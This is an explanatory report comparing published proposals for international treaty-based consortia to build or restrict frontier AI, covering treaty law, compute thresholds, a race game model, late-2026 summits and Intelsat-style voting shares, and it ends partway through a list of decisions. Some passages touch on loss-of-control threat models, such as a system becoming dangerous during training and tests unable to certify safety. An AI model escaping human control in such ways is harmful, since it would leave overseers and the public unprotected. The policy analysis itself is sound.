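# Treaty-based consortia for advanced AI development

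## What is a treaty-based AI consortium, and does one exist?

A treaty-based AI consortium is a body that several states would set up by treaty to build the most powerful AI systems together, or to control who may build them. The members would also promise not to develop such systems outside the consortium or without its approval. This exclusivity clause distinguishes a consortium from a shared laboratory. Researchers and campaign groups have published designs for such a body since 2023. No state had signed a treaty of this kind by December 2026, and none of that autumn's AI summits opened negotiations on one.

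Proposals differ on which systems they cover. Some cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Others cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that people do, or superintelligence, AI substantially more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. A clause about frontier AI would affect companies as soon as it came into force, while a clause about superintelligence could leave today's companies unaffected for as long as the members agreed that nobody was close to building it.

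### Inspectorates, bans and partnerships

An inspectorate checks AI systems that others build but does not build any itself. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty along these lines. Companies would keep their laboratories, but developers using more than a set amount of computation would face rigorous oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit their models, security and management, and could pause projects whose risks were unacceptable.

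A treaty that bans development forbids everyone, including the treaty body, from developing AI past a certain point. It still needs inspectors but not a joint laboratory. One proposal in the review by Scholefield and colleagues would lift the ban once adequate safety and control methods existed.

In a voluntary research partnership, members develop AI together without restraining anyone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies outside the United States and China, pool chips, researchers and data until they can produce their own frontier models. It cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Such a partnership would not require American or Chinese companies to change course, and part of its purpose is to catch up with them.

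A consortium combines AI development and limits on it in one agreement. In practice, the line between a consortium and other kinds of agreement is blurry. Some drafts give a joint laboratory the sole right to build AI up to a set level of computing power and ban everything above it. Others have no joint laboratory and instead have the members license outside developers, which is close to what an inspectorate does. But a licensing consortium decides who may build at all, while an inspectorate mostly checks whether developers have followed the rules.

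### How a treaty binds a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states, and it binds a state because that state consented to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the general rules. Most states have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts much of the convention as customary law.

Once negotiators agree on a text, governments sign it, but for most large treaties a signature does not yet commit the state to the terms. Until a signatory makes clear that it will not join, it must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. A state commits itself by ratifying the treaty, which means formally declaring its consent, usually after approval at home. In the United States, ratification requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. Some signatories never ratify. In 1996 the United States signed the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions,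 but it has never ratified it.

A ratified treaty takes effect only when it meets its own conditions for entry into force, often a minimum number of ratifications. Drafters can also require ratification by particular states. This protects early joiners from being bound while their main rival is not, but it also lets each named state block the treaty from taking effect. Once the treaty is in force, each party must carry it out in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

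A treaty generally binds only the states that agree to it. An outsider can accept an obligation in writing, and a rule that states widely follow as law can become binding custom, but a majority of the world's governments cannot impose a treaty on a state that refuses it. If thirty states formed an AI consortium, their treaty would not restrict what a thirty-first state that stayed out could train. The members could only agree among themselves how to treat that state, for instance by refusing to sell it chips, and older treaties might limit those measures.

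Treaties also bind states, and most developers of frontier AI are firms. Each party would have to pass laws imposing the exclusivity clause on its own companies. If a party's president supported the treaty but its legislature refused to pass those laws, the country could be in breach even though none of its companies had broken domestic law.

### Training runs, weights and chips

Developers make an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of chips process a huge body of data for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the final numbers, called the model weights, can run the model without repeating the training. A consortium therefore has to guard both the training run and the weights.

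The economic argument for sharing a training run is that it costs a great deal no matter how many people later use the model. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the computing cluster behind it will rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period.

Analysts usually measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and hardware in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and a chip with three times its performance counts as three H100-equivalents. One H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at peak. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so if they reach 40% of peak, each H100 sustains about 4×10^14 operations per second. Actual utilization varies, so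 conversions on this basis are rough.

At the sustained rate, one chip needs 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to do 10^21 operations. The other figures scale from this one. The thresholds in the right-hand column come from the review by Scholefield and colleagues.

| Total FLOP | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | Where the figure serves as a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1 | The lowest line in a proposed treaty |
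| 10^23 | 100 | A draft that would reserve anything larger for a joint laboratory |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | Two further proposals |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | The EU AI Act's test for "systemic risk" |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | President Biden's 2023 order on reporting, since revoked |

The proposed thresholds vary widely. A threshold of 10^21 FLOP would cover a graduate student using one rented chip, while a threshold of 10^26 would cover only very large industrial projects. The draft that provides for a joint laboratory above 10^23 FLOP would also forbid everyone from exceeding 2.5×10^25 FLOP, or about 25,000 H100s running for the same 29 days.

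Compute thresholds set the amount of computation, measured in FLOP, above which a run needs permission or is illegal. They are popular because more computation has tended to produce more capable models and because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. But the link between computation and capability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature, and researchers disagree on whether to count only the main training run or also the computation used to improve and run the model afterwards. Better algorithms also keep lowering the amount of computation a given capability requires, so a fixed threshold becomes less strict every year. One proposal has the parties meet at least annually to revise it, while other researchers think revisions are needed every couple of months.

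### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

The case for a consortium starts from a fear, shared by developers and governments, that whoever slows down will lose the lead to a rival. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced his company from the idea, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. In the same report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "a race to the bottom on AI safety". President Trump has long held that regulation would slow American innovation and help China lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

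A simple game shows the structure. Two states each choose to restrain their AI development or to race. The illustrative scores run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's score first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone doesn't change the outcome, because each side gains by breaking it.

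Now add an exclusivity clause and inspectors who catch a secret project with probability *p*. Suppose a caught cheat loses the shared benefits and drops to 1, while the honest state, warned in time, resumes its own work and gets 2. Cheating on an honest partner is then worth 4(1−*p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Honesty is worth 3. Cheating stops paying once *p* exceeds one third. With *p* at 80% the table becomes:

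| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1.8, 1.6 |
| **A races** | 1.6, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

With checking, each side does best to show restraint if the other does. But if one side races, the other still does better by racing too (2 against 1.8), so the agreement holds only while each side expects the other to keep it.

The result is sensitive to the scores. If the score for an undetected win rises from 4 to 10, which is how a government might value sole possession of superintelligence, inspectors need to catch more than 78% of cheats instead of a third. If it falls below 3, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else, governments have no incentive to cheat even without a treaty. Much of the disagreement over whether a consortium is necessary is about this score.

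The two states are also equals in the game, but not in reality. A state that is well ahead may expect to win an open race and so value "both race" at 3.5. It would then be worse off under mutual restraint than in a race, however good the inspectors are, and the other members would have to offer it something more.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

The United States holds about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Abecassis and colleagues. In October 2025, the count was 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 combined. Epoch AI counts the large clusters it can identify, so the shares are more reliable than the totals, which have certainly grown in the year since.

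At the sustained rate of 4×10^14, the American machines together could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three days, the Chinese machines in about 12 and the other six countries' machines in about 37. No real run could use all of a country's machines at once, but these rough figures explain why Abecassis and colleagues think a partnership of middle powers could get near the frontier. They also imply that an exclusivity clause signed by every state except the United States and China would not cover about nine-tenths of known computing power.

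Neither of the two has accepted anything like such a clause. According to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared during the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists as signatories the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government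 of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

The signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating models, publish the non-sensitive results and warn one another of serious incidents. Developers agreed to have ways to shut their systems down. These commitments are voluntary, and no signatory promised not to build anything. By 23 November, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles before selling in a market.

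Washington's position shifted in the same weeks. On 19 November Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that the United States would oppose regulation that stifled it. The reports differ on what kind of regulation he was refusing. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) paraphrases him as opposing "stringent regulation", while News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The quoted wording is worse for a consortium because it rejects international rules in particular, whereas IANS's wording would rule out strong rules of any origin.

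A day later, back in Washington, Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ found no details on what these would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. The two governments had already agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the two leaders also reached an understanding in Shenzhen that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. A deal between these two states alone would cover about 90% of known computing power, so even a vague one deserves attention. But the guardrails could as easily be a hotline as a limit on training runs, and at the same press conference Trump promised more American data centres and said that US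 companies would not be allowed to build them abroad.

The UN route is broader and slower. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The summit's own call asked states only to begin discussions. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the meeting sought common principles and methods that each state could adapt to its own system, rather than a treaty or binding rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and says he will urge his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI.

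## Which consortia have been proposed, and what is the case for each?

The published designs range from a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly to a shared research budget with no prohibitions attached. Supporters of the strict designs mostly fear that someone will lose control of a very powerful AI system, while supporters of the loose ones mostly fear that their own country will have no such system. Seven European governments have begun to act on the second fear.

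### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one of the strictest designs that would still allow advanced AI to be built. One institution would have the sole right to develop it, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else. The ban would cover training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about what a thousand H100s could do in a month. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse anything larger, and would withhold chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules. Developers of narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans, could continue their work.

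Any state could join the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed. They suggested that the United States and China might sponsor it with a small coalition, and that national bans might come before the treaty. Most members would be bound by the ban and share the benefits but would not take part in the research, which vetted scientists would do on computers with no internet connection. The laboratory might be in Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

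The threshold was severe even then, because the ban would have begun at a twentieth of the compute OpenAI had already used to train GPT-4, its strongest model that year. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

Under many oversight schemes, models are tested after training. Hausenloy and colleagues think that is too late, because a system could improve rapidly during training and become dangerous before anyone examined it. They want constant supervision, with the means to abort a run, and conclude that one institution should have a monopoly on such runs. That conclusion is disputable, since resident inspectors could in principle watch runs at several companies. But those companies would still have the same reason to hurry, which a monopoly would remove.

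MAGIC's staff would begin with models roughly as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people can understand and limit, instead of models whose inner workings even their developers cannot explain. They would move slowly to more capable models if they proved a model safe, and otherwise stop building and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to be scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Members would share these tools.

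The draft Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation, also from 2023, is stricter still. Its Joint AI Safety Laboratory would have a monopoly on training runs between 10^23 and 2.5×10^25 FLOP. Nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed the upper limit, which is only slightly more than GPT-4 needed, whereas MAGIC's laboratory could in principle train a model of any size. Scholefield and colleagues attribute the idea to Tolga Bilge, who also proposes that the laboratory work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

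The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) avoids fixed numerical thresholds. States would agree on general principles first and add protocols on urgent matters later, and a joint laboratory would take over any model whose risks exceeded a "tolerable" level. This standard copes better with improving algorithms than a fixed number does, but two governments could disagree about whether a model had exceeded it. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, combines compute thresholds with a "CERN for AI Safety", where countries would pool money and expertise for safety research.

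### Would an exempt laboratory be any safer?

Some supporters of a compute cap oppose any exemption from it. They argue that the cap makes sense because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and a joint laboratory doesn't know either. Physical security and background checks help prevent a model from being stolen but do not make it controllable. If training runs just above the cap are harmless, governments will want to do them for their own purposes. If those runs are dangerous, the joint laboratory should not do them either. They also argue that politicians can more easily defend a rule that binds everyone than one that lets only a chosen group take the risks and gain the benefits.

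In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that under a global cap, MAGIC could study dangerous systems without getting caught in a race. A company that stops to investigate a strange result loses ground to its rivals, but MAGIC would have no rivals and could take its time. This is a good reply to the worry about haste, but it does not help if the method itself is unsound, because a careful team would then have the same accident later.

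Hausenloy and colleagues rely on the rule that the laboratory stops when it cannot prove safety. This rule works only if the proof is reliable. Scholefield and colleagues found that researchers generally regard AI testing as immature, because slight rewording of a test can significantly change a model's results and no one can foresee every situation in which a model might do harm. They quote the British government's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

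Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that the laboratory's safety research could itself produce dangerous knowledge, which strengthens the objection. If the laboratory, while trying to rely less on black-box models, learned to get the same ability out of a much smaller one, anyone who obtained that technique could apply it to the largest models and gain a great deal of capability. They would therefore vet every result before showing it even to scientists from member states. They also accept that a monopoly might slow safety research, because a variety of groups would probably make faster progress, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise.

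*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves out the exemption and instead sets conditions for lifting the ban. Parties would prohibit all civilian and military systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulate those above 10^21, and negotiate to create an agency that would enforce the ban and study how to control powerful systems. The agency could lift the ban once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. The draft does not specify whether the agency could train models above the cap to get that evidence. If it could, it would be much like MAGIC; otherwise, its researchers would have to learn about powerful systems by studying models below the cap.

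Miotti has since moved further from the joint laboratory. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), an essay for the magazine Persuasion, does not propose one. It calls an international prohibition "the only solution" because no technical means of controlling superintelligence is in sight. Parties would prevent its development at home and use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation to deter anyone else. Miotti, who now heads the campaign group ControlAI, adds that even if one scientist found a way to control superintelligence, another company or country could still go ahead with an unsafe version. But that is an argument for restricting development to a single project, which MAGIC would do. The 2026 position differs from MAGIC because it is pessimistic about the research.

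The new position is also narrower in one respect, since the essay names only superintelligence and gives no threshold, while the 2023 draft would have banned every system above a fixed amount of computation. Frontier developers could presumably continue until governments agreed that they were getting close to superintelligence. In September, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

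### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has tried to design a consortium that the United States would agree to join. He named the plan "Intelsat for AGI" after the organisation that the United States and its partners set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. He describes it in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note published by the research group Forethought. He calls the note work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

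The project would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. MacAskill's definition of AGI also requires the system to work more cheaply than human experts. Nine states would found the project. Five, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China might one day join. He does not make China a founder because he presumes that the United States would refuse. Other states and very large companies could buy in later.

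Private companies would build the AI under contract, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the obvious candidates. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI arriving or by 2045, whichever came first.

MacAskill's exclusivity clause has members "ban all frontier training runs outside of the project" in one place, but in another they only stop training frontier models for AI research and development. The narrower wording might let a member's company train a frontier model for drug design, but it would be hard to apply because general-purpose models can do both kinds of work.

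In the Forethought note, MacAskill attributes most of the benefit to two things. The first is a monopoly, even a short one. He expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast, and he thinks that being able to pause for even a few months during it could be hugely valuable. A project with no close rival could more easily pause, hold back military uses and guard its model weights. The second is that no single country would control superintelligence, which lowers the risk of a world dictatorship. He argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a typical leader in a coalition is safer than whoever happens to lead one country. But under his plan the United States could decide most questions alone, which weakens this argument.

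He compares the project with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Where a joint project does better | Where it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | More checks on any one country; more legitimate; likelier to share benefits formally; perhaps a larger lead over rivals | More bureaucracy, which could mean delay or incompetence; more people who could leak secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | Likelier to be a monopoly, so less racing; more government help with security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
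| A project led by the UN | Easier to achieve; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

MacAskill tentatively concludes that a joint project is the most desirable of the feasible options, but the size of its advantage depends on the alternative. A joint project would spread power out if the United States were otherwise about to take over AI development, but would concentrate it if the alternative were five competing companies under a competent regulator. MacAskill names this as one of his main hesitations. A coalition of democracies would also probably exclude China, so the members' monopoly would cover only their own companies while the most serious race continued.

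The plan would also speed AI up. MacAskill would have the project fund training runs three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to put it decisively ahead. The resulting lead can be roughly estimated from Abecassis and colleagues' projection that the cost of the leading run will grow about 2.4-fold a year between 2025 and 2028. At that pace, a rival would need about 15 months to match a run three times larger, and about two years and eight months to match one ten times larger. The true lead would be shorter, since improving chips let the same money buy more computation each year. But the world would also get those larger models that much sooner. MacAskill accepts this, saying he would "gladly trade" earlier AGI for more control over its development. The trade is worth making only if the people in charge can use a pause to make the system safe, and Miotti thinks they cannot.

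### An allied partnership, an agency and a chip agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes building up to a joint project in stages. Governments would begin with national rules for large training runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would harmonise those rules and check that countries applied them. A Secure Chips Agreement would press countries to comply by barring those without certified rules from importing advanced AI chips. Finally, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs at heavily guarded sites.

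Belfield proposes that the partnership grow in five phases. The members would agree on a pilot, run it, increase their investment based on the results, bring in the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. MAGIC would be exclusive from the start, but in the early phases of Belfield's plan, a company outside the partnership could still train frontier models if it satisfied its own regulator and could get the chips.

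The argument for the partnership is that somebody will build enormous AI projects anyway. In 2024 Belfield thought a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, was possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, five gigawatts of power (about as much as a city of a million people uses) and hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the largest companies and richest states could afford. He argues that an allied project could be more legitimate than a corporate or national one, more secure, and less likely to provoke rivals. The security argument had some force at the time, because no AI company had reached the third level of RAND's five-level security scale, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The fifth level is meant to stop leading states.

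The chip agreement is the most original part, and it relies on how few firms make advanced chips. Many steps in AI chip production have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. A few governments could therefore enforce the agreement where the chips are made, at least until other countries learned to make the same equipment.

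Belfield's timetable is harder to defend. He says building these institutions may take years or decades, but he expects the giant training runs by 2030. If both are right, the pilot would still be producing its first lessons when companies were training the models the partnership is meant to take over. Leaving adversaries until the last phase is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the project would be non-adversarial, because China would see a US-led group gathering chips and researchers for some years before anyone offered it an agreement.

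The financial argument for sharing depends on widely varying cost estimates. MacAskill says that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for 2028, and extending their growth rate to 2030 gives about $37 billion for a run and about $75 billion for the computing cluster. If MacAskill's figure is right, even the United States might want partners to share the bill. At $37 billion, the big American technology companies could pay for a run themselves, and the financial case for a consortium would apply mainly to smaller countries. Belfield admits that his own case would be much weaker if larger runs stopped producing better models, or if better algorithms made them unnecessary.

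### Pooling without a ban

Abecassis and colleagues warn in their blueprint that the bridge powers may not be able to build frontier AI at all. If they then adopted American or Chinese systems, the suppliers could take their data, raise prices, withhold the best models or cut off access. If they avoided those systems, they would fall behind in industry, science and defence.

The warning about dependency no longer rests on speculation, because a government has cut off access since the blueprint appeared in November 2025. In the first half of 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, and Anthropic had to disable both, according to Miotti's essay for Persuasion. The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026) reported that European capitals were alarmed and that France's foreign minister warned of a "kill switch" in foreign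 hands. It put the share of Europeans who use American AI models at 70 to 80 per cent. On 30 November the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that with foreign AI "others will decide what we get", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

Abecassis and colleagues consider three alternatives to a partnership and reject them all. Importing closed models leaves a country at risk of being cut off. Building a national champion is expensive, and each country duplicates the others' work. Downloading open models, whose weights are public, is the strongest alternative, since by the blueprint's own account some are only about three months behind closed models on certain abilities. Abecassis and colleagues reply that open models carry licences that can rule out military use, and that governments will probably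 stop companies from publishing weights once the models are dangerous enough. The country with the best AI would also earn the money to improve it, while its followers would have to pay to keep up.

The partnership would let its members keep their own AI projects, and no exclusivity clause protects it from outside competitors. Its timeline for pooled computing power was optimistic. The blueprint relied on five European gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027, but the EU opened the tender, for up to seven sites, only in July 2026. According to *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026), awards should come in early 2027 and the sites should open within 18 months of the contracts. On that schedule, many of the chips may not be running until the second half of 2028.

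On talent, Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That total includes people who left for American companies years ago, so it is the number of researchers the partnership could try to recruit, not the number it already has. The claim about data is more modest. Members would share the cost of expert labelling, which is the expensive part because most of the raw text is already public.

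Abecassis and colleagues think the partnership could get near the frontier without matching American spending, and cite the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came fairly close on smaller budgets. They also see a market for reliable AI in industries that need to trust their tools. But even a successful partnership would depend on foreign hardware. Avcioglu notes that the Commission has signed letters of intent for the gigafactories with the American chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so the American government could still interrupt the supply of new chips.

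The partnership's obvious drawback for AI safety is that it would add another competitor to a race that MAGIC is meant to end. Its supporters can answer that a group with its own frontier model would have something to bargain with when the United States and China discussed limits. Abecassis and colleagues describe such models as "valuable cards" in future negotiations. It is uncertain whether the members would ever bargain away models they had spent billions to get.

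### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a way to pool public computing capacity and private investment in one research laboratory. EFAI is the closest any group of governments has come to the blueprint.

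Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* describes a legal structure with two layers. The states would form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), an EU legal form for joint digital projects, to hold their computing time. The EDIC would own the laboratory, a non-profit European company that would hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. The seven governments need no new treaty because the Commission can establish an EDIC by decision when member states apply. Other states can join later. Neither body exists yet, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations.

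The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million of that over five years. The partners include AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. They will contribute some of this as computing time and engineering help, and the founders have not said how much will be cash. A billion euros would pay for less than a fifth of the leading training run that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028.

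The governments are also considering a contribution of 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. GPUs are the kind of chip to which the H100 belongs. The states have not said which chips they would provide, so any conversion is a guess, but if all of them were H100s working at 4×10^14 operations per second, the sum would be:

100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10^14 operations ≈ 1.4×10^26 FLOP a year

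A total of 100 million GPU hours a year is the output of about 11,400 H100s running continuously. The same hours on chips three times as fast would provide three times the computation. A tenth of the yearly total would be enough to train a model above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The American machines that Epoch AI counted in October 2025 could do the whole year's computation in less than four days. No single model would get all of the hours, because the laboratory will divide them among several teams. The hours would also be much less useful for a large training run if they were spread across many small sites instead of one large cluster.

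Reports differ on whether the laboratory will try to build frontier models. Telecompaper describes a laboratory for frontier AI models that will reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* and Libnanews describe research beyond today's language models, into models of the physical world, new training methods, and tools for science. The research agenda is more realistic with this budget. The founders also want open science and new companies, and they have not decided which results or model weights the laboratory will publish. A member of a strict consortium could not leave that question open, because published weights would let any outsider run the model.

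Because EFAI forbids nothing, the seven governments have shown only that a joint laboratory can start quickly when no one has to stop doing anything. That is weak evidence about whether they would accept an exclusivity clause.

### A ban, or shares in the companies

Others, at the opposite extreme, think that nobody should build superintelligence, even jointly. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that has long warned about AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict the most dangerous research, while people kept access to today's safe applications. The ban would last until researchers had found adequate safeguards, which could take decades.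 An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, carried a warning that its writers were not policymakers or experts in international law.

The argument starts from a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. If they are right, a joint laboratory would only change who caused the extinction. The MIRI draft does not depend on extinction being certain, though. It considers how governments should respond if the chance were "only" 10 per cent.

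A ban would take more away from members than a consortium would. A joint laboratory gives researchers somewhere to work and governments a share in the results. Under the MIRI draft, members mainly get safety and keep the AI they already have. The draft also restricts research, which is much harder to monitor than a data centre because it happens partly in people's heads. But a ban avoids the problem of the exempt laboratory, and no member needs to worry that another will seize control of a joint project just as it succeeds.

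The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed the reverse in his "open global investment" model (2025). Companies would keep building AGI, governments would set rules for safety and corporate conduct, and investors from any country, including foreign governments, could buy shares. This could begin almost at once under existing company law, and a country with no AI industry could share in the profits without negotiating a treaty. But a small shareholder has little influence over what a company builds, and the company's home government could still take control of it. The model also would not stop rival companies or states from racing, so it addresses the distribution of wealth better than the danger that the strict designs target.

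The table orders the designs by how strictly they limit AI development outside the consortium, from the MIRI draft, the strictest, to Bostrom's model, the loosest.

| Design | Members | Who builds | What members forbid outside | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | Coalition led by the United States and China | Nobody above the limits | Large training runs and dangerous research, everywhere | No one can yet build superintelligence safely |
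| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation, 2023 | States that join the treaty | Joint laboratory, up to 2.5×10^25 FLOP | Runs above 10^23 FLOP | Study risky models in one place, below a fixed ceiling |
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | Open to all states | One joint institution | Runs above 10^24 FLOP | Supervise training from the start, without a race |
| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought, 2026 | Nine founders, others later | Companies under contract | Frontier training runs | Gain time to pause; keep any one state from sole control |
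| Allied partnership, Belfield, 2024 | United States, allies, companies | Public-private project | Nothing at first; other projects join later, and states without certified rules get no advanced chips | Safer and more legitimate than corporate or national giants |
| Bridge-power partnership, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025 | Mid-sized economies | Joint partnership | Nothing | Escape dependence on American and Chinese AI |
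| EFAI, 2026 | Seven EU states, open to others | Non-profit laboratory | Nothing | Fund research too large for universities and too distant for investors |
| Open global investment, Bostrom, 2025 | No treaty; investors anywhere | Companies | Nothing beyond national regulation | Share the profits quickly under existing law |

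## Who would decide, and could the strongest member be outvoted?

Most published designs for a consortium leave out the voting rules, but MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" specifies them, with percentages. Under those rules, the other members could sometimes block the United States but never outvote it.

### How the votes divide

Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. In the plan published by Forethought, the United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, which are non-members that agree not to train frontier models themselves. They would split half of this share equally and the other half by population. Later buyers could purchase the remaining 23% in stages, but companies that bought shares would receive profits but no vote.

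Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix counts nine kinds of decision as major:

- which company gets the contract to develop AGI
- limits on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave (for example, that it must not be loyal to any one country or person)
- when to deploy a model
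- whether to hand intellectual property to a private company
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to turn away a would-be member that is willing to pay and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the consortium's agreements

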